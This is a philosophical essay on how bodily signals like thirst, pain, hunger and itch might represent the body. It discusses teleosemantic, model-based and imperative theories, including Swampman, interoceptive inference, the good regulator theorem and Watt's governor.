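Some philosophers think that simple signals have no single content. Karl Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness, which does little harm. Others try to combine the candidate contents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses the problem using neurons that fire when a dragonfly's prey appears. Manolo Martínez proposes that the content in such cases is the natural kind that explains why the various properties usually occur together. For the drinking neuron, that would presumably be dehydration. This proposal is attractive, but it implies that the neuron misrepresents the animal's state when it fires after a salty meal, even though the animal should drink then.

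### Receptors and relays

William Ramsey objects that a state can have the function these theories describe and still be a mere relay. The firing pin in a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet. Gunsmiths put the pin there because its movement depends on the trigger, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. We can describe the drinking neuron in the same way, since salt makes it fire and its firing makes the animal drink.

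Dretske can answer that the neuron has its place in the circuit because of what it indicates, so its information helps explain why the animal drinks when it does. But the same is true of the pin, so this reply doesn't distinguish the neuron from it. Tyler Burge similarly objects that such theories imply that plants and bacteria have representations, which he thinks explain nothing there. Marc Artiga accepts that simple organisms have representations but denies that they are useless there.

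It seems better to require more of a representation than a function. Peter Schulte requires sensory systems to have constancy mechanisms, such as those that make a cup look the same size from near and far even though its retinal image changes. The simplified neuron has nothing like this. Patrick Butlin requires an active consumer, in which one process generates behaviour and a distinct process fits it to the surroundings. Thirst plausibly meets this condition, since one process makes an animal seek water and another guides it round obstacles. The firing pin fails both requirements. So Ramsey's objection does show that function alone is not enough for representation. It is strong against an isolated receptor but weaker against one that belongs to a flexible system.

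### Senses that serve the organism

Akins (1996), in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, argues against the assumption that the senses have the function of indicating things. Akins thinks philosophers treat the senses as measuring instruments. Van Westen (2023), in *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception*, explains that this picture has three parts: a signal occurs when and only when a particular stimulus is present, the signal's structure mirrors that of external events, and the signal neither exaggerates nor omits anything.

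Temperature receptors in the skin don't fit this view. A cold receptor's steady firing rate rises and then falls across its temperature range, so two different temperatures can produce the same rate. *Closing the Representational Gap* (Parchment 2016) describes further mismatches in Akins's evidence. The ratio of cold to warm receptors varies across the body, so someone wading into a cold lake feels the same water as colder in some places than in others. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Such a system measures temperature poorly but responds well to changes that could injure the body. Akins calls it narcissistic, and argues that we should ask what a sense does before asking what it detects. On Akins's view, many sensory signals may not be about anything.

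Crawford Elder replied in 1998 that Millikan's theory already treats starting and steering behaviour as the main function of a sensory system. Features of the world matter on this theory because signals steer behaviour successfully only when they correspond to those features. Elder allowed that the details probably differ between temperature and senses such as vision or smell. Van Westen defends a similar view, on which a signal's content is only the part of its information that explains how the system performs its task. Van Westen also doubts that the ambiguous firing rates matter much, because the brain can combine signals from different receptors. In mice, warming excites one group of nerve fibres and silences another, a pattern that cooling doesn't produce.

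I think Elder and van Westen have the better of this.

 

Akins's evidence shows that the receptors don't represent temperature in degrees, but they could still represent "too cold for this patch of skin", which can also be true or false. This is hardly a concession for interoception, since interoceptive signals are supposed to be about the organism's own condition.

### Pain without damage

Bodily feelings raise a harder problem, because they often occur without the conditions they supposedly represent. Coninx (2021), in *Strong representationalism and bodily sensations*, uses this point to argue against the view that what a sensation represents wholly determines how it feels. If pain represents tissue damage, pain without damage should be rare, but persistent pain affects about 20% of people, often without matching damage. Muscles hurt during exercise long before they are in danger. An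 inflamed appendix can cause pain across the whole lower abdomen. The intensity of a pain also depends on anxiety, expectations and whether people can see their own body. Hunger doesn't closely follow how empty the stomach is, and people start to itch when they watch others scratch.

A defender of the function-based view can reply that pain can give frequent false alarms and still be useful, because it also protects against real injuries. Blinking protects the eye even if most blinks are unnecessary, and Millikan requires only that a signal was right often enough to be useful. Coninx answers that an unnecessary blink does little harm, whereas pain disrupts attention, thought and movement. This isn't decisive, because missing a real injury is harmful too, and Coninx acknowledges that people who can't feel pain at all fare worse than people with pathological pain. Coninx's stronger answer is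 that many supposed false alarms are themselves useful. Pain during exercise helps people judge their effort, so it seems odd to count it as a failure.

Perhaps pain represents harm rather than damage. Exhaustion could then count as harm, and the same wound could be more harmful in a dangerous place than in a safe one. Coninx objects that hunger and itch would also represent harm, so content could no longer explain why the three feel different. Millikan's theory could distinguish them because each has a different consumer. Hunger would represent the condition in which eating helps, itch the condition in which scratching helps, and pain the condition in which protecting the body helps. But the behaviour would then largely determine the content, which fits Coninx's suggestion that the actions these sensations prompt matter more than the conditions that cause them.

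### A duplicate without a history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson, on a day when Davidson is dehydrated. The copy, whom philosophers call Swampman, has salty blood. His neurons fire, and he finds a stream, drinks and recovers. But no process of selection or learning has shaped any part of him, so according to standard teleosemantic theories, his neurons represent nothing.

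Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies that science groups things by whatever explains why they are alike. Real animals resemble one another because of their shared history, while Swampman resembles them by accident, so our intuitions about him are little evidence about representation. *What really lives in the swamp?* accepts this reply but uses the example differently. If Davidson were sent to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and the scientists weren't told which was which, both laboratories could explain equally well how their subject remembers or finds his way around. History therefore seems to add nothing to explanations that appeal to representations, just as a can opener's colour adds nothing to an explanation of how it opens cans.

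A teleosemanticist could answer that history explains why the neuron's firing and the need for water go together in Davidson, whereas in Swampman they go together by coincidence. The laboratories' explanations don't cover this difference, because they concern how a capacity works, not where it came from. So the disagreement is partly about whether representations are supposed to explain only how behaviour comes about, or also why it suits the animal's situation.

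Other philosophers look for functions that don't depend on the past. *Functions and mental representation* uses a version of Swampman based on modern genetics to argue against theories that derive functions from evolution. Cao proposes a notion of function based on the present, and Heemskerk (2025), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, combines such a notion with a measure of information. On Heemskerk's theory, functions first narrow down the candidates for what a state represents. The state then represents the candidate in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information, meaning the one about which it reduces uncertainty most. The first step matters for the drinking neuron, because its firing probably shares more information with its own membrane than with the blood.

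Timothy Schroeder's version of this view suits bodily signals particularly well because it derives functions from regulation, and body temperature is one of his examples. A system gives something a function by correcting it whenever it departs from a goal. Swampman's body does this just as Davidson's does. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, objects that such a system must be disposed to make the correction, and that this disposition depends on its circumstances. If the actual circumstances count, a person's visual states lose their content as soon as the person is blindfolded, and a faulty drinking neuron would stop representing anything when it should count as misrepresenting. If only normal circumstances count, we need to know what makes them normal, and the most plausible answer is history. The objection shows how hard it is to explain error without appealing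 to the past, though it doesn't show that Swampman represents nothing.

### Damasio's maps and the pilot

These theories could give Damasio a more precise reply to Searle. A brainstem pattern is about dehydration if natural selection favoured it for responding to dehydration, or for guiding corrections that work when the animal is dehydrated. It is wrong when it occurs in an animal that isn't dehydrated. Papineau (2016) holds in *Teleosemantics* that unconscious states can represent in the fullest sense, so on his view the pattern doesn't have to be felt.

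On this view, whether the as-if loop misrepresents the body depends on why the loop evolved. If it evolved because simulating a racing heart helped our ancestors understand other people, the simulation isn't an error about the person's own heart. But it may be an error if it is only a side effect of a system for regulating the heart. Brain scans alone can't show which explanation is correct.

There is no reason to think that natural selection favoured brains for thinking badly when they lack oxygen, so the pilot's impaired judgement represents nothing, however closely it covaries with oxygen levels. The carotid bodies, by contrast, presumably evolved to increase breathing when oxygen is low, so on both Neander's theory and Millikan's, the pilot's body plausibly represents the shortage even while the pilot feels fine.

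The two theories also disagree about the pilot's central chemoreceptors, which represent carbon dioxide accurately on Neander's theory but arguably misrepresent the need to breathe on Millikan's. The pilot's euphoria is an error only if feeling well has the function of indicating that the body is in good condition, and if the euphoria is that same feeling occurring at the wrong time.

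## The view that representing the body requires a model of it

William Ramsey, who doubts that simple receptors represent anything and compares them to a gun's firing pin, accepts that maps represent. The lines on a street map relate to one another roughly as the streets do, and people rely on this to find their way. Philosophers call a map a structural representation because the relations among its parts mirror relations in what it represents. If the brain has to represent the body in this way, it needs more than a receptor that fires when the blood is salty. It needs something closer to a working model, whose parts affect one another as salt, water and drinking do.

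### What makes something a map

Paweł Gładziejewski developed Ramsey's comparison into four conditions. The representation's structure must correspond to that of its subject. The system must use this correspondence, so that it does better when the match is good (Nicholas Shea calls such a correspondence exploitable). The system must be able to use the representation when its subject is out of reach, as a tourist in a hotel room uses a map to plan tomorrow's walk. And it must be able to detect errors in the representation, if only through the failure of actions based on it.

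Correspondence and use aren't enough for representation. A key works only because its ridges match the pins of a lock, but we wouldn't say the key represents the lock. Damasio's definition of a body map requires even less, since it mentions only layout. His as-if loop, which simulates bodily reactions, would add the ability to run independently of the body.

The four conditions together may be too strong. *Madness Rather Than Method*, a critique of Gładziejewski's book, argues that structural representations aren't the only genuine ones, and that one of the conditions excludes biologically plausible cases. The requirement that error be detectable seems open to this sort of objection, because an animal that badly misjudges its blood sugar and dies without finding out has still misjudged it. Van Westen likewise accepts representations that merely correlate with what they represent, and thinks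 philosophers often build too much into the concept, including a strong resemblance. So the four conditions probably describe a clear case of representation rather than the minimum required for one.

### Predicting the body

According to the theory of interoceptive inference, the brain has a model of this kind. Anil Seth proposed one version, and Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kyle Simmons proposed another. In both, this is a generative model that predicts the signals the body is about to send. The difference between the predicted and actual signals is the prediction error, which the brain can reduce by revising its estimate of the body's state or by changing the body until the signals match. Seth thinks emotions depend on the brain's best guesses about what is causing its bodily signals. Barrett and Simmons suggest that the areas of cortex that control the internal organs issue the predictions,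 and that the insula compares them with the incoming signals.

How far the brain should revise its estimate depends on how reliable the signal is. Suppose it expects a body temperature of 37.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and gets a reading of 38.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The precision of each is 1 divided by the standard deviation squared, which gives 25 for the expectation and 6.25 for the reading. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is the average weighted by precision:

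(25 × 37.0 + 6.25 × 38.0) / (25 + 6.25) = 37.2 °C

The reading is one degree above the expectation, but the estimate moves by only 0.2 degrees. With a better sensor that had a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate would move to 37.8.

This explains misrepresentation neatly. If the body is at 38 °C, the estimate of 37.2 is wrong, even though nothing has broken and the brain has used its evidence well. It would also explain why pain depends partly on what people expect, a dependence Coninx used to argue against the idea that pain simply signals damage. It might also help explain the pilot's complacency, if a strong expectation of normal oxygen outweighs a weak signal from the carotid bodies, though this is speculation.

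The arithmetic doesn't show that there is a model, however. A pointer attached to two springs, one pulling it towards 37 with a stiffness of 25 and the other towards 38 with a stiffness of 6.25, will come to rest at 37.2. A generative model has to capture what causes what, not just average. For instance, it has to capture that running warms the body and sweating cools it, so that it makes different predictions for a runner and someone asleep. Any structural correspondence would lie in these causal relations.

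An expectation that the brain enforces is also odd. If the brain expects a body temperature of 37°C and responds to a reading of 38°C by making the body sweat until the reading falls to 37°C, then 37°C is a target as much as a forecast.

### A simulated heart

Most early work on interoceptive inference was conceptual. *In the Body's Eye* (Allen, Levy and colleagues, 2022) presents a small working model in which a simulated subject looks at pictures while its heart beats. The subject has to infer whether the picture shows something alarming, such as a spider, or harmless, such as flowers. It also has to infer whether its heart is contracting (systole) or refilling (diastole).

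When the subject is relaxed, its heart goes through two steps of diastole and one of systole. When it is aroused, the heart skips a step of diastole, so it beats faster and spends half its time contracting instead of a third. During systole, the subject gets no information from the picture. The subject has a built-in preference for being in systole when it sees a spider and in diastole when it doesn't. Arousal is therefore the preferred response to a spider, but it makes it harder for the subject to see whether there is one.

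Allen and colleagues ran the simulation 60 times. In half the runs, they "lesioned" the subject's sense of its own heart by making the signal no better than a coin toss. Every subject saw flowers for 14 trials, then a spider, followed by 85 more trials. In the healthy subjects, the heart sped up after the spider, and the probability they assigned to seeing a spider next rose from about 25% to almost 65%. Even during the flowers, this probability rose by about 5 percentage points at each heart contraction, because the subject briefly lost its evidence that all was well.

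The lesioned subjects reacted less to the spider because they couldn't tell whether they had seen it during diastole, when vision is reliable, or during systole, and so gave what they saw less weight. But while they were seeing flowers, they had also expected a spider with a probability 5 to 10 percentage points higher. Allen and colleagues compare this to hallucination, though that comparison is too strong for such a modest rise.

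Allen and colleagues also simulated heart rates, which averaged 63.5 beats per minute in a healthy subject and 84 in one with a strong prior expectation of being aroused. The average was 59.5 in a subject with perfectly precise heart signals, but they had also given that subject a stronger bias towards relaxing, so its slower pulse can't be attributed to precision alone.

The simulated subject comes close to meeting all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. Its model corresponds to its heart and guides its responses, and the subject can still form expectations about the next beat when the signal is worthless and revise its estimates when they don't fit the evidence. But the correspondence was stipulated, because Allen and colleagues made the subject's model identical to the process that generated its heartbeats and pictures. The subject could therefore be wrong about what its heart was doing,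 but never about how its heart worked.

Allen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of principle, and it is a good one. It shows that a system with such a model would startle much as people do, but it is much weaker evidence that people have one. Experiments on real hearts disagree about whether a heartbeat sharpens or dulls perception of the outside world, and they say that their model allows for either, depending on its settings. That may be correct, but it makes the model harder to refute.

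### Models and the messages between them

In theories like this, the brain contains a stack of models. Each sends predictions to the level below and receives prediction errors in return. The models have plenty of internal structure, but a prediction error that amounts to "one degree too high" has hardly any, so it is hard to see how the error could represent anything by resemblance.

In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) propose that the models represent by their structure and the messages represent by their function, in Millikan's sense. A prediction represents some state of affairs outside the system of models, and a prediction error represents the discrepancy between the two. In the temperature example, the level that receives the error raises its estimate by 0.2 °C, which helps only if the body is warmer than predicted. If a damaged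 nerve produced the error, the message is false.

Function can also help with a weakness in the structural view, which is that resemblance doesn't pick out one subject. A model of your temperature matches your identical twin's temperature about as well, and perhaps that of a well-controlled water tank. Presumably it is a model of your body because its job is to predict signals from your body. *Moderate Predictive Processing* argues that the predictive framework alone doesn't have enough constraints to settle what its models are about, and recommends caution about calling them representations.

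The drawback of appealing to function is that the old disputes about what a state represents still arise. If Neander and Millikan disagree about whether a neuron represents salt or the need for water, they can have the same disagreement about a prediction error. Pain and Mann offer their proposal to people who already want to describe predictive systems as representing things, and don't try to convince those who think these systems have no representations at all.

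### Whether regulation requires a model

Some people think we don't need to look for a model in the brain, because anything that regulates well must have one. They usually cite Conant and Ashby (1970), who concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that the brain must model its environment.

In their set-up, an outcome Z depends on the state S of a system and the response R of a regulator. Regulation is best when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

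H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy in outcomes always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, so its responses are a function of the system's states, h: S → R.

For example, an animal might be in cold air half the time and warm air the other half. Shivering in the cold and sweating in the warmth both keep its temperature at 37 °C, but sweating in the cold lowers it to 35 °C. If the animal always responds correctly, the entropy of its temperature is zero. If it sweats on one cold occasion in ten, it ends up at 35 °C 5% of the time, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the best regulator never lets one state lead to two different outcomes. If two responses to a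 state have the same outcome, alternating between them has no benefit, and the simplest regulator uses only one.

The argument is reasonable, but it establishes much less than the title suggests. It doesn't require the regulator to contain parts that correspond to parts of the system. The function h could even assign the same response to every state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copied the system's state to its output would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about that state. Conant and Ashby themselves allowed that more complicated regulators could do equally well without being models. Their measure of success is also odd, because by that measure a corpse in a room at a constant 20 °C has a perfectly regulated temperature.

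*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports similar criticisms of how loosely the theorem defines "model" and "goodness", and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. People still cite the theorem for the stronger claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts because of the theorem that regulation requires an internal model and that even a thermostat has one, but denies that this would make a thermostat conscious.

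Conant and Ashby's best biological example is a cow. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin detects the cold and the nervous system responds before the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby consider this kind of regulation superior, since a regulator that waits for an error can never eliminate errors completely. A fixed connection from the skin to the muscles would be enough to produce this apparent foresight, so anticipation alone isn't evidence of a model. The same caution applies to interpreting recordings of anticipation in living brains.

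Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator would need to store a model. The regulator receives some information early and has to keep it until later, storing as little as it can. Further information then determines which of many problems it faces, and it has to choose the best response to that problem. Because it doesn't know in advance which facts will matter, the least it can store is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system, given what it has observed.

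These conditions fit some kinds of bodily regulation better than others. An animal that ate something salty this morning doesn't need to remember the salt, because its blood is still salty and its brain can check again. But water that it has swallowed and not yet absorbed doesn't show up in the blood, so a brain that stops the animal drinking at the right time has to keep some record of it. Even then, a simple count of swallows might be enough if drinking were the only decision that depended on that record.

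### The steam-engine governor

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder offered a famous example of regulation without representation. James Watt needed to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes his solution, a governor in which the flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. The governor does this without the separate steps a computer would take to measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a correction.

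William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. The angle carries information about the speed, the valve uses it, and Watt put the arms there for that reason. Van Gelder thought the relation between angle and speed was too intricate for this. For arms of length l on a spindle turning at a rate Ω, the angle θ changes according to

d²θ/dt² = Ω² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

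where g is the acceleration due to gravity and r reflects friction. When the arms are out and steady, the left side and the friction term are both zero, so cos θ = g/(lΩ²). With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34° at 60 turns a minute and 62° at 80. But if the engine suddenly speeds up from 60 to 80, the arms are still at 34° for a moment. Bechtel could say that they briefly misrepresent the speed. Van Gelder could say that they are simply on their way outwards, as the equation predicts, and that calling this an error explains nothing further.

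*Representation in Dynamical Systems* suggests that people resist Bechtel's reading mostly because the governor's parts interact only by physically pushing one another. *Feedback Control without Information Processing* makes the related point that you can't repair a faulty cistern float by adjusting some part that only processes information, and have to do something like change the angle of its arm. But physical force can't be decisive, because changes in membrane tension also make the drinking neuron fire.

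Gładziejewski's conditions are more helpful here. Larger arm angles correspond to higher speeds, and the valve depends on this correspondence. But the arms drop as soon as the spindle stops, and the governor cannot detect when an angle is wrong. It therefore has a part that covaries with speed and a consumer for that part, but it does not have a model in the sense that a map is one.

The governor is a counterexample to the popular version of Conant and Ashby's claim, because it worked well enough for industry. It isn't strictly a counterexample to their theorem, which concerns the best possible regulators, because an engine with a simple governor settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. The control of breathing by carbon dioxide may likewise be good enough for an animal.

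### Whether the model belongs to the organism

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), which Seth co-wrote, distinguishes being a model from having one. An outside observer can treat the governor as a model of its surroundings, but the governor doesn't use a model to infer anything. On this view, a brain that generates predictions and corrects them does have a model. The suggested test is whether the hypothesis that a system has a model leads researchers to testable predictions they would not otherwise have made.

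Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give the observer a larger role. They prove that whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. Let R be a set of combined states of system and environment, all of them acceptable, such that once the pair is in R it stays there. When the system is in state x, the observer credits it with the belief that the environment is in one of the states

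ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

Suppose a thermostat that works well has its heater on only when the room is between 19 and 22 °C. The observer can then interpret "on" as the belief that the room is in that range.

The theorem covers every successful regulator because its requirements are so weak. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer credits it with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, but leave open how to measure the difference. They also insist that an interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make it possible exist in the system's behaviour.

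Two features of the theorem matter more for representing the body than the doorstop example does. First, the beliefs are automatically true as long as the pair remains in R, so the thermostat can be wrong only when it has left the conditions in which its success is guaranteed. The brain in the temperature example, by contrast, could be wrong by 0.8 °C during ordinary regulation. Second, the beliefs are about whatever lies outside the system, even if the system regulates itself. An animal that controls its own temperature therefore gets a model of its surroundings. It gets a model of its body only if the observer draws the boundary around the brain and counts the body as part of the environment.

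So success at regulation can't show that an organism has a model of its body. Researchers would have better evidence if they could change one expectation, leave the body and its receptors alone, and find that behaviour changed to suit the new expectation. This is easy in Allen and colleagues' simulation, where the expectations are stored numbers, and in robots whose engineers gave them explicit models of themselves, but it is much harder in people. Allen and colleagues hope that researchers will fit their model to real heartbeats. A good fit would show only that the heart behaves as if the brain had those expectations, just as the pointer between two springs behaves as if it were weighing evidence.

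## The view that bodily signals are commands

An expectation that the brain enforces, such as a body temperature of 37 °C, works more like a command than a forecast. The philosophers Richard Hall and Colin Klein think many bodily feelings are commands, and that an itch, for example, is a command to scratch. Klein thinks pain is only a command, while Hall thinks it also describes the body.

### Describing and directing

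"The ankle is damaged" has what philosophers call indicative content, which is true or false depending on the state of the ankle. "Protect the ankle" has imperative content, which can be obeyed or disobeyed but is neither true nor false. If a person disobeys the command, that doesn't mean the command was faulty. Both sentences are about the ankle, so both count as representations.

*The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives* (Kononova, 2025) applies the two views to a family of states that people feel at once as bodily sensations, as pleasant or unpleasant, and as urges to act.

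| Feeling | As a description | As a command |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Fluid is low | Drink |
| Itch | The skin here is irritated | Scratch here |
| Breathlessness | Oxygen is low | Breathe in |
| Nausea | The stomach is failing to digest its contents | Vomit |
| Pain in the ankle | The ankle is damaged | Protect the ankle |

A command doesn't have to describe the body accurately. Someone who thinks air hunger describes the body has to say whether it is about carbon dioxide, acid or oxygen, but Klein can say it is simply an order to breathe. Likewise, thirst could make an animal drink even if its brain contained no map of a dehydrated body. Klein still faces part of this problem, though, because it is unclear whether thirst is an order to swallow liquid or to dilute the blood, and drinking seawater would obey only the first.

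Commands can also go wrong without being false. In complex regional pain syndrome, severe pain persists in a limb after an injury has healed. If the pain describes damage, it is false. Kononova objects that if the pain is only a command, nothing distinguishes it from ordinary pain, because commands can't misrepresent. But Klein can reply that the pain system has the function of ordering protection when protection helps, and that here it is malfunctioning, like a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast.

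Kononova also argues that the brain couldn't control hormones and metabolism without accurate representations of what is happening in the body. Watt's governor is a reason to doubt this, since it regulates an engine without a model of it. And even if the brain uses such representations to control the kidneys, thirst needn't be one of them.

### The case for commands

Hall begins with the link between itching and scratching, which seems closer than ordinary cause and effect. It is hard to explain what an itch is without mentioning scratching, whereas the sound of rain doesn't call for any particular action. Hall explains the link by claiming that the action is part of what the itch represents.

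According to a review of Klein's book *What the Body Commands*, he argues that a command is more useful than a description when a situation requires action. He compares pain to shouting "Drop your end!" at someone helping to move furniture, which works better than describing the problem. Klein adds that a bodily feeling has many causes but prompts one type of action. For example, parasites and various skin conditions all cause itching, and scratching is the response to all of them.

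Manolo Martínez and Klein make this argument more formally in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (2016), using a signalling game. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on the signal. Both do better when the act suits the state. Suppose four equally common injuries all produce the same signal, which always makes an animal guard its leg. Anyone who detected the signal could predict the act with certainty but would have only a one-in-four chance of naming the injury. This suggests that the signal is more about the act than about the injury.

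However, the conclusion depends on how we count states and acts. If we treat the four injuries as one state, "leg damaged", and limping, licking and lying still as three acts, the signal seems to be more about the injury. Kononova makes a related objection to Klein, who groups pulling away from a stove and resting a sprained ankle as protection. Vomiting also protects people from poison, and urinating protects the bladder. If "protect" covers all of these, it doesn't distinguish pain from nausea. If Klein narrows it to actions that restore damaged tissue, it leaves out headaches and period pain, which people mostly wait out or treat with a painkiller.

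Klein also relies on the poor correlation between pain and injury. Pain without damage is common, as Coninx discusses, and injury can also occur without pain. Beecher questioned more than 200 wounded soldiers in a Second World War field hospital, and 32% reported no pain. Melzack, Wall and Ty found that 37% of 138 emergency patients had felt no pain when they were injured.

Kononova gives good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Beecher asked the soldiers whether they were in pain as they lay there, and many wounds hurt only when the injured person moves. The emergency patients did feel pain later. Delayed pain is also a difficulty for Klein's view, because a person with a fresh stab wound needs protection at least as much as information.

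### Why anyone would obey

People often ignore commands. Bain (2011), in *The Imperative View of Pain*, gives the example of a five-year-old who retaliates by ordering a parent to bed without dinner. The parent understands the order but has no urge to obey it. So even if pain is a command, that doesn't explain why people in pain want to do something about it.

Klein's later answer is that people accept the body as an authority on its own needs because they care about their bodies. Kononova doubts that they accept this authority. People drink coffee to suppress tiredness and take painkillers when pain is inconvenient. Those with years of unexplained pain have good reason to stop trusting the pain, yet it doesn't seem to motivate them any less. The coffee example is a weak objection, since people can accept an authority and still overrule it, but chronic pain is a stronger one. Klein says the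 attitude is innate and hard to overcome, but an attitude that survives years of contrary evidence looks more like a fixed connection between pain and motivation than like trust. If so, the idea of authority explains little about why pain motivates people.

### Where it hurts, and how much

One pain is a dull ache in the knee and another is a sharp sting in the thumb, and a bare order to protect something doesn't explain the difference. Klein tries to derive such differences from the details of the order. A pain's location is the body part to protect, its intensity is the order's priority, and its quality depends on the kind of protection ordered. The sharp pain of touching a hot stove is an order to pull away, and the ache of the healing burn is an order to treat the skin gently.

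The proposal works well for burns and sprains but less well for pains inside the torso. A person passing a kidney stone can do almost nothing to protect the kidney, and Bain asks whether labour pains really command a mother to avoid contractions. Klein replies in *Imperativism*, a blog post on objections to the theory, that a headache is plainly an order to protect the head, even if protecting it does no good. The reply is fair, since an order can be useless, but "protect your head" hardly explains why one headache throbs and another feels like a tight band.

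Klein denies that hunger and thirst have a location to explain. On this view, a dry mouth merely accompanies thirst. Kononova cites mixed evidence. Rats dehydrated by a drug that didn't reduce their saliva still drank, which suggests that thirst doesn't require a dry mouth. But people with rolls of cotton wool in their mouths drank more and for longer, so dryness seems to contribute to the urge to drink.

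These features are easier to explain if bodily signals are descriptions. On this view, a pain is in the knee because it represents damage there, and it is intense because it represents a lot of damage. People also use their feelings as evidence, as when a weightlifter judges from fatigue whether to attempt another set. Kononova thinks this view can survive the objection that pain is often inaccurate. People are very bad at perceiving their own heartbeats, but nobody concludes from this that the sensation of a heartbeat is about something other than the heart.

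Kononova argues that treating bodily signals as descriptions leaves out the urge to act. On this view, the urge to drink is part of thirst, rather than a wish that the brain's general decision-making adds to a signal that water is lacking. A wish to visit Paris responds to hotel prices, whereas hunger doesn't go away when people learn that they should lose weight. People with pica crave chalk or soap while knowing that it isn't food. Heart patients who notice their pulse racing may decide to rest, but that decision isn't part of the sensation in the way that the urge to scratch is part of an itch.

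These arguments, like the ones about location, assume that what a state represents determines how it feels. Anyone who rejects that assumption, as Coninx does, can say that thirst describes a lack of water and that the urge is a further effect of the same brain activity. So the arguments show that description alone doesn't explain the feeling of thirst, but not that thirst also has imperative content.

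### Hunger as a desire

A desire directs action without being an order from anyone. Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023) that hunger is simply a desire to eat, which the body's appetite system produces through hormones such as ghrelin. This desire gives a person a reason to eat, without assuming anything further about the body's authority. A hungry person can put off lunch to examine a PhD student, so the reason doesn't compel them to eat. Hunger also guides learning. A hungry traveller who finds a good meal down an obscure street will tend to go back there when hungry, because eating is itself the reward, long before the body has absorbed any energy.

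Matthen denies that any sensation is part of hunger. Extreme hunger comes with stomach pangs, but mild hunger at a person's usual lunchtime often doesn't. People recognise a pang as a hunger pang only because it accompanies the desire to eat. They also say that they are hungry, not that their stomachs are.

Matthen argues that the body can't just report an energy shortage and leave the rest to a general desire to stay healthy, because there is no single fact to report. Hunger comes at regular times of day, with the smell of good food, in company, and when people wrongly believe they ate little at their last meal. These triggers make sense as parts of a strategy for keeping energy stores steady where food is scarce, but they have no bodily condition in common.

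This account of hunger is persuasive, and simpler than Klein's. It doesn't obviously extend to pain, which does have a location, and Matthen allows that pain and itch may combine a sensation with a desire. The argument that hunger doesn't describe anything is also incomplete. Matthen writes that appetite's one function is to determine when it is right to eat, but whether now is a good time to eat is a matter of fact, and hunger could be wrong about it.

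### Signals that do both

In Ruth Millikan's theory, one signal can both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a rabbit detects a predator, it thumps the ground and the others run or freeze. The thump helps only if a predator is nearby and the other rabbits react, so Millikan takes it to mean both "danger here" and "take cover". She thinks such signals came before separate beliefs and intentions, and that human brains still use them. On this view, thirst would mean something like "water is low; drink".

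Kononova argues that the view that bodily signals both describe and command does worse than either half alone. One objection is that thirst often begins before the body is short of water, so it may describe a future shortage. But if the animal obeys the signal and drinks, it prevents the shortage and makes the description false. The objection is ingenious but not decisive. A rabbit's warning thump is about the danger rather than the deaths, so it isn't false when every rabbit escapes. Thirst could similarly be about a shortage that will develop unless the animal drinks.

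Another objection is that the urge to urinate would then describe something trivial. Urinating empties even a bladder that is 10% full, so acting on the urge succeeds however full the bladder is, and the urge could describe only that there is something to empty. But stopping to urinate every ten minutes would be a poor way to live. The urge was useful in the past because it tended to come when the bladder was full enough to be worth emptying.

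Kononova's argument is stronger for pain. A simple combined signal should go with one kind of condition and one kind of response, and pain has too many of both. People in pain pull away, keep still, rub the spot, swear or call for help. A pain's intensity and urgency can also differ. A badly injured parent whose child is freezing has something more urgent to do than tend the wound, and working out what matters most requires information that the injury doesn't provide. Coninx argues similarly in *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) that theorists can't find a command that all pains share and only pains have, and that adding a description to the command doesn't help.

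### Kononova's layers

Nausea can occur without any urge to vomit, and people sometimes vomit without feeling sick first. Kononova takes this as a sign that several representations are involved, and sketches a theory with three. The brain represents events in the body, such as a disturbance in the stomach. It also sends commands directly to the systems that control movement. Adults automatically suppress most of these commands and feel the suppressed ones as urges. Another system learns from infancy which events and commands go together, and infers what the body needs. On this account, nausea represents an unmet need for an empty stomach. It has a location because it includes the stomach disturbance, and it can begin before there is any command to vomit.

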